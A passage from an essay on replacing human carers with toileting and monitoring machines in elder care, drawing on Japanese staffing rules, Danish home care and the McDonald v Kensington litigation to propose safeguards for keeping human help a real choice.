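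If budgets fell, the same machines could have the opposite effect. A manager who cannot recruit uses a robot to make the job bearable, but one who has to cut 5 per cent from the wage bill may use it to show that a smaller team can cope. Few managers in the 2017 data faced such cuts, so the data cannot show how managers would respond to them.

Japan is still raising what it pays for care. *令和8年度介護報酬改定について*, a health ministry document from January 2026, describes an interim rise of 2.03 per cent in care fees to fund higher pay. People working in care are to get 10,000 yen more a month, and care workers whose employers are working on productivity or on cooperation with other providers are to get another 7,000 yen. But 石橋 (2026), in *令和9年度介護報酬改定に向けた注目点*, a note from the think tank Daiwa Institute of Research, expects the cost of care benefits to keep rising towards 2040 and urges the government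 to carry out planned reforms of benefits and charges. Productivity is also one of the main themes of the next full revision of fees, due in 2027.

### Japan's lower staffing requirements

The Japanese government has begun to let some nursing homes with monitoring technology employ fewer people. Homes can get a bonus for having extra staff at night. As a first step, in 2018, the ministry reduced the staffing required for this bonus by 0.1 of a worker in homes where monitoring devices covered at least 15 per cent of residents and a committee oversaw their use.

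Few homes used this at first. According to the summary of the ministry's 2018 survey, only 5.8 per cent of 583 eligible homes with monitoring devices had applied for the bonus under the new rule. In the full report, of the 40 homes that had applied or planned to, 30 had enough staff to meet the normal standard anyway, and only three relied on the lower one. The most common reason for not applying was also that homes already had enough staff. A lower requirement does not reduce staffing in homes that are well above it, but it allows them to make larger cuts later.

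In 2024 the ministry went further and lowered the minimum staffing for certain residential homes, known as *tokutei shisetsu*, which include private care homes. *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況*, a Cabinet Office paper from December 2023, traces the change to a December 2021 proposal by SOMPO Care, a care company, to use technology to run homes with fewer staff than the standard. These homes normally need one full-time-equivalent carer or nurse for every three residents who need care. According to a ministry slide on the change, homes that use several kinds of technology may have 0.9 instead of one.

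For a home with 60 such residents, the minimum falls from 20 full-time-equivalent workers to 18. If a full-time worker has a 40-hour week, this reduces the minimum staff time per resident from about 114 minutes a day to about 103. The 11-minute difference is longer than one of Hilda's toilet visits. Some of the staff time goes to paperwork and other work done out of residents' sight.

厚生労働省's draft of the rule, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, sets serious conditions. A home must first try the technology for at least three months at normal staffing levels. A committee that includes care staff must confirm that residents are safe, quality has held up and staff are under less strain. The home may not then go below the staffing level the trial supported. It must also give staff proper breaks, have people living nearby who can come in an emergency, check its devices regularly and keep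 visiting residents who need visits.

These conditions make reckless staff cuts less likely, but a home could meet all of them, cut staff carefully, and still leave its residents with less time with people. Although the rule is mainly about monitoring, it also affects intimate care, because the workers a home no longer employs would have answered the bell when someone needed the toilet.

The 2018 survey gives some idea of where the time saved by monitoring goes. Among the 3,068 workers who used monitoring devices, 64 per cent said they could tell how a resident was without going to the room, and 31.5 per cent said they made fewer visits to rooms. Only 12.4 per cent said they had enough time to talk to residents and care for them. Workers ticked statements from a list, so some may have skipped one that was true, but far more reported making fewer visits than having enough time for residents.

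The 2024 rule appears to remain in place, since Yokohama's July 2026 guidance for care homes, *軽費老人ホーム集団指導講習会*, still lists it. The Cabinet Office paper also mentioned a proposal to extend such relaxations to other kinds of home before the next fee revision if national trials went well. In August 2026 the committee that advises on care fees returned to the subject with a ministry paper, *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進*, which defines productivity partly as reducing staff workload.

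Homes also earn money by using technology and reporting the results. 広島県's *介護ロボットやICT等のテクノロジーの活用促進* describes monthly payments, introduced in 2024, of 10 units for homes with at least one device and 100 units for those with several devices, a suitable division of work and data showing improvement. A unit is worth about ten yen, so even the higher payment is only about 1,000 yen a month per resident. This is too little to make a home replace its carers, and far less than it gains from being able to employ two fewer workers.

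### Fewer visits at home

Substitution is easier to see in home care, where a service sends a helper to one person and can stop the visits. Danish municipalities have given some older people robot vacuum cleaners instead of sending a home helper to vacuum. Vacuuming isn't intimate, so embarrassment is hardly a factor, and many people may find the robot more convenient than waiting for the helper. But the helper might also have changed a light bulb or noticed that there was no food in the fridge. If the municipality assessed only the need for a clean floor, the robot fully meets that need, and the person loses the other help without anyone having decided that it was unnecessary.

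Wash-and-dry toilets raise the same issue. Of the Danish users, Emily was happy to do without home care once she had the toilet, whereas Ellen had to insist on keeping her assistant. The municipality's accounts would show the same saving for both women. Someone as unhappy as Ellen but less forceful might have lost the help.

The clearest case of reduced helper hours comes from the Japanese manual on toileting machines. An 83-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease lived with her husband, who cared for her, and had helpers available around the clock. She walked unsteadily and used a commode or the ordinary toilet depending on her symptoms, which varied during the day. 松井 and colleagues report that after she got a sealing toilet, the helper service covered only the daytime, and they list this among the machine's advantages.

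The woman rated the machine highly, or at least wanted to keep it, and her apathy score improved from 20 to 11. Having no strangers in the house at night could be a relief for both people in the household. Whoever disposed of the waste also found the task much easier, and their strain score fell from 5, the maximum, to 1, the minimum.

But the machine could not do everything the night helpers had done. She was not confident about operating it, so a carer pressed the buttons. Helping her get to the toilet was as hard as before, rated 4 out of 5. If she needed that help at night, her husband was the obvious person to give it. The manual gives no score for the overall burden on him before or after the night visits stopped.

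## Keeping human care a real choice

The Japanese woman with Parkinson's disease at least wanted to keep her sealing toilet, whereas Elaine McDonald, the former ballerina, did not want the incontinence pads her London council offered in place of her night-time carer. The judges' reasoning about the pads would also apply to most toileting machines.

### The night carer and the pads

McDonald had a stroke in 1999 that severely limited her mobility, and she later broke her hip in a fall. A bladder condition made her urinate two or three times a night. She couldn't safely reach a toilet or commode without help, but she was not incontinent. In 2007, Kensington and Chelsea council began providing 70 hours of night-time care a week. In November 2008 it told her it was cutting her weekly care budget from £703 to £450, on the assumption that she would wear pads at night. She argued that she would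 "lose all sense of dignity", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014).

The council said pads would protect McDonald from falls and give her more privacy and independence. People say much the same about toileting machines. But McDonald objected to being treated as incontinent, not to having a carer. Council staff also noted that other clients had disliked the idea of pads but accepted them after a trial. That may be true, but someone who has lost her night carer has every reason to get used to pads, so her later approval is weak evidence that she didn't need the carer.

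The legal dispute depended on how the council had described her need. Several of its assessments said she needed help to use the commode at night. In a 2010 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal explained that a need described this specifically obliged the council to send a carer, but that if her need was more generally to urinate safely at night, the council could consider the cost and choose pads. In November 2009, council staff reviewed her care plan and wrote of her "night-time toileting needs". The judges accepted this as a reassessment.

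McDonald lost her case, *R (on the application of McDonald) v Royal Borough of Kensington* (2011), by four votes to one in the UK Supreme Court. The majority held that the council had respected her dignity by letting her choose the details of her care package, and that the interests of its other clients would have justified any interference with her private life. Lady Hale, dissenting, thought it irrational to confuse a need for help to reach a commode with a need for protection from uncontrollable bodily functions. Local Government Lawyer's *Proposed change in care package for disabled woman not unlawful* reported that the ruling would probably give councils more discretion, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission called it "a serious setback".

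McDonald then took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, which treated the cut as an interference with her right to respect for private life. It found a violation only from 21 November 2008 to 4 November 2009, when the council was not providing the care that its own assessment called for. After that date, the Court considered the cut lawful and proportionate. It gives governments wide freedom to balance one person's interests against the community's, especially when they are dividing up scarce resources. The Court awarded her 1,000 euros, a small sum partly because a carer had still come at least four nights a week during the period of the violation and her partner had helped on the others. Her night care ended completely in September 2011.

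Oxford Human Rights Hub's *McDonald v UK* opens with the question of whether McDonald had won. She had lost on the point that matters most to other older people. A council that consults a person, reassesses their need and follows its own rules may be able to replace their carer with equipment they hate. The judges left open whether human rights law ever requires a state to provide care of this kind.

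A council might have an even stronger case with a good machine than with pads, because a sealing toilet, unlike pads, would not require a continent woman to behave as if she were incontinent. The toilet would not have replaced McDonald's carer, though, because she needed help whenever she moved from place to place.

### What official bodies say about human contact

The clearest call for a right to a human carer comes from *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and members of national parliaments sit in its assembly. The assembly proposed guidelines recognising that older and disabled people should be able "to choose to have contact with a human being rather than a robot".

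The assembly can only make recommendations. Member governments replied six months later, through the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They "noted" the proposal and asked a steering committee to take the concern into account in its work on older people's rights, but created no new right. The proposed wording would also let a care home provide "contact with a human being" at lunch and leave all the washing to machines. And a right to avoid robots would not have helped McDonald avoid pads.

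The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) stated that robots should complement human abilities, not replace them, and that replacing people could dehumanise care. Members also hoped that robots would give staff more time for diagnosis and planning treatment, but did not mention time for conversation. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation and placed no duty on care homes.

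In its March 2020 opinion *Robotics for Good Care*, the German Ethics Council recognised that some people want a carer with them even while they wash, but others find the carer's presence deeply disturbing. It advised staff to explain the alternatives to a machine and what would happen if the person refused it. It also said that care which only a person can give well should not become hard to get, and that money for robots should not come out of other care. The council's press release, *Opportunities for care through responsible use of robotics* (2020), adds that nobody should use robots against the will of the people receiving care or merely for efficiency.

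The council also wanted care guidelines to list the tasks that machines may take over and the areas that should stay free of robots. Such a list would not work well for intimate care, because one resident may want a machine for a task that another wants a person to do. The council did recognise that residents should be able to choose robots as well as human care. If research showed that some robots were a basic part of good care, homes might have to offer them.

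A United Nations treaty could eventually go further than advice. According to the United Nations, a working group of governments has a mandate to draft a legally binding instrument on older people's human rights. The group first met in July 2026, which the International Federation on Ageing (2026) called a historic first step. In the transcript of the second day, the United Nations' *Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons (IGWG)* (2026), delegates were still discussing the structure and guiding principles. Andorra wanted explicit protection for informed consent and long-term care, while China warned that nobody could produce a binding instrument overnight. In late October, the commissioners for older people in Northern Ireland and Wales were still arguing for a convention in *Supporting the next steps towards strengthening the human rights of older people* (Commissioner for Older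 People for Northern Ireland). A finished treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and judges might still defer to governments on spending.

Only two of these texts are binding. The McDonald judgment binds the United Kingdom, and Japan's 2024 rule on lower staffing binds the homes that use it. Neither lets a resident insist that a person help her use the toilet, so most of the protection has to come from local rules, contracts and funders' conditions.

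### Five safeguards

**A right to refuse a machine without losing hours of human care** would stop a municipality from delivering a wash toilet and then cancelling the help, as Ellen's municipality in Denmark planned to do. McDonald's case shows how such a right can fail. If it protects only the hours that a person's assessed need requires, the council can cut those hours by redefining the need. The right should therefore name the task, such as help to reach the toilet at night. McDonald's council also suggested that she move to sheltered housing with round-the-clock support, and a right to refuse is much less useful to someone who must leave her home to use it. The right also does little for people who dislike making demands.

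**Equal price and waiting time.** A resident can keep all her hours of human care on paper and still have little choice if a carer costs extra or takes half an hour to come. A home can easily charge the same for both, but waiting is harder to equalise because a toilet beside the bed is always available and a carer isn't. The home could instead promise a maximum wait, say five minutes. It should report nights separately, because quick responses at noon could keep the average under five minutes even if responses at three in the morning were slow. The wait should be measured until help begins, since staff can answer a bell by looking in, switching it off and promising to come back. Even if the carer comes promptly, she may be rough, which would still leave the resident with a poor alternative to the machine.

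When a machine does 40 minutes of the daily work a carer used to do with Hilda, a rule could require the home to spend some of that time with her in another way, so that she doesn't lose company. But nobody is alerted when a carer misses coffee with her, so it will be the first thing dropped when a carer is ill. The German Ethics Council warned that staff might get extra work elsewhere instead of more time for each person. If the home has to give back every minute, it also has less reason to buy machines for residents who want them. Giving back half might be a fair compromise. Hilda should be free to turn the company down, or she would have to accept conversations she doesn't want in order to have privacy in the bathroom.

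Assessors have less reason to understate a person's need when they do not hold the budget. McDonald's council assessed her need, paid for her care and reviewed the need again after she had gone to court. In an earlier document, someone had changed her "substantial" need for help at night to a "moderate" one. An assessor who does not hold the budget but relies on the council for work may still learn to recommend only what it will fund, and the council can still meet a vaguely worded need in the cheapest way. But separating assessment from the budget is useful even when there isn't enough money, because the record then shows that a need was not met, when it might otherwise have understated the need.

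**Published contact time.** A home could publish how many minutes a day its residents spend with staff, which staffing figures do not show. An average can hide a resident who gets little contact. If nine residents get 65 minutes each and the tenth gets 15, the average is still 60. The home should therefore also publish the lowest figures, and report separately on residents who use care machines, without identifying anyone. Staff may record minutes they never spent, but checking with sensors would bring surveillance into the bathroom. An outside observer who visits a few times a year would be less intrusive.

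If a funder could insist on only two of these, the best choices would be waiting time and contact time, because outsiders can check both. A home that cuts too many staff will find it hard to make both figures look good.

### Testing whether a choice depends on the wait

A care home can also find out how far slow service is driving residents towards machines. Suppose that 100 residents are all able to use a toileting machine by themselves. While a carer takes 25 minutes to come, 80 per cent of them choose the machine. The home then brings in enough staff for a carer to come immediately, and 45 per cent choose it. These numbers are invented. If nobody goes off human help because it has become quicker, the residents fall into three groups:

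| Residents | Choice when a carer takes 25 minutes | Choice when both are immediate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Machine | Machine |
| 35 | Machine | Carer |
| 20 | Carer | Carer |

The wait explains why 35 of the 80 residents who first chose the machine (44 per cent) did so. While carers were slow, the home could not tell these 35 from the 45 who would choose the machine anyway. A manager who planned staffing from the first result would expect 20 residents to want a carer, when 55 would want one who came promptly.

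The 45 per cent is not a final measure of how many people prefer machines, because some of them may be avoiding strangers or rough handling. The home could find out by repeating the test with a regular carer. The other 35 per cent may still want the machine at night or when they can't wait at all. If 80 per cent had chosen the machine both times, the home could have ruled out waiting as the reason, but not poor care.

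A home can run this test by recording residents' choices at its carers' present speed, then adding staff for a month and recording the choices again. It should not slow its carers down for the test. Adding the staff to different wards at different times would help to rule out other causes of the change, such as a popular new carer. Small homes would need to pool their results. With two separate groups of 100 residents, the margin of error would put the true difference between roughly 22 and 48 percentage points. With two groups of 20, it could be anywhere from 7 to 63.

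### When there are too few carers

Many homes could not find the extra staff for such a month, let alone keep them. Suppose one carer is looking after 20 residents at night and two bells ring at once. Vera can use the sealing toilet beside her bed but would rather have a person help her. Nora cannot stand, and no machine in the home can help her without a carer. If Vera has a guaranteed right to a person, Nora may lie in a wet bed while the carer is with Vera. This is the best argument against guaranteeing human care, because the guarantee can harm someone who has no alternative.

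McDonald's council made the same argument about money. A night carer would have cost £22,270 a year, from the budget that paid for all other community care for adults in the borough. The rest of her care cost £450 a week, or £23,400 a year, so the money for a night carer could have covered nearly all the care of another person with a similar package. McDonald replied that the borough was one of the wealthiest in the country, but the judges in Strasbourg left the national authorities to balance her needs against other people's. In Japan, carers are so scarce that even a wealthy town might have nobody to hire.

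The objection is right that Nora should come first. A workable guarantee needs an order of priority. It would put people who cannot use a machine first, then people who find it frightening or humiliating, and finally people who mildly prefer a human carer. This order would have favoured McDonald, since she could not reach any toilet by herself.

Residents who like machines also free up time for those who don't. Suppose each of the 100 residents in the test needs one eight-minute visit:

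| Arrangement | Residents a carer helps | Carers' time |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 800 minutes |
| Machines, and carers who come promptly | 55 | 440 minutes |
| Machines, and carers who take 25 minutes | 20 | 160 minutes |

Offering a real choice takes 280 more minutes of staff time than letting the wait for a carer push residents towards the machine, but 360 fewer than having no machines. The saving would be smaller in practice, because someone has to empty and clean the machines. A home that could just about cope before it bought them should be able to offer most residents a choice afterwards, though a home that was already failing may not be able to.

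A rule for sharing out human care also matters more when staff are short. Without one, human care tends to go to residents who complain or whose children complain, while those who hate to be a burden let others have it. A guarantee of human care would make this worse if only confident residents used it. The home should therefore guarantee everyone some daily time with a person before it lets anyone choose who helps with a particular task.

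None of this provides another carer tonight. If Nora needs the only one, Vera will have to use the toilet beside her bed. Staff can at least tell her the real reason instead of claiming that the machine is more dignified, and record "no carer available" rather than "prefers machine". Then she can be among the first to get a choice when the home fills its empty post. Better pay might bring more people into care work over the years, but a government has less reason to fund it if records lead it to believe that residents like Vera prefer machines.
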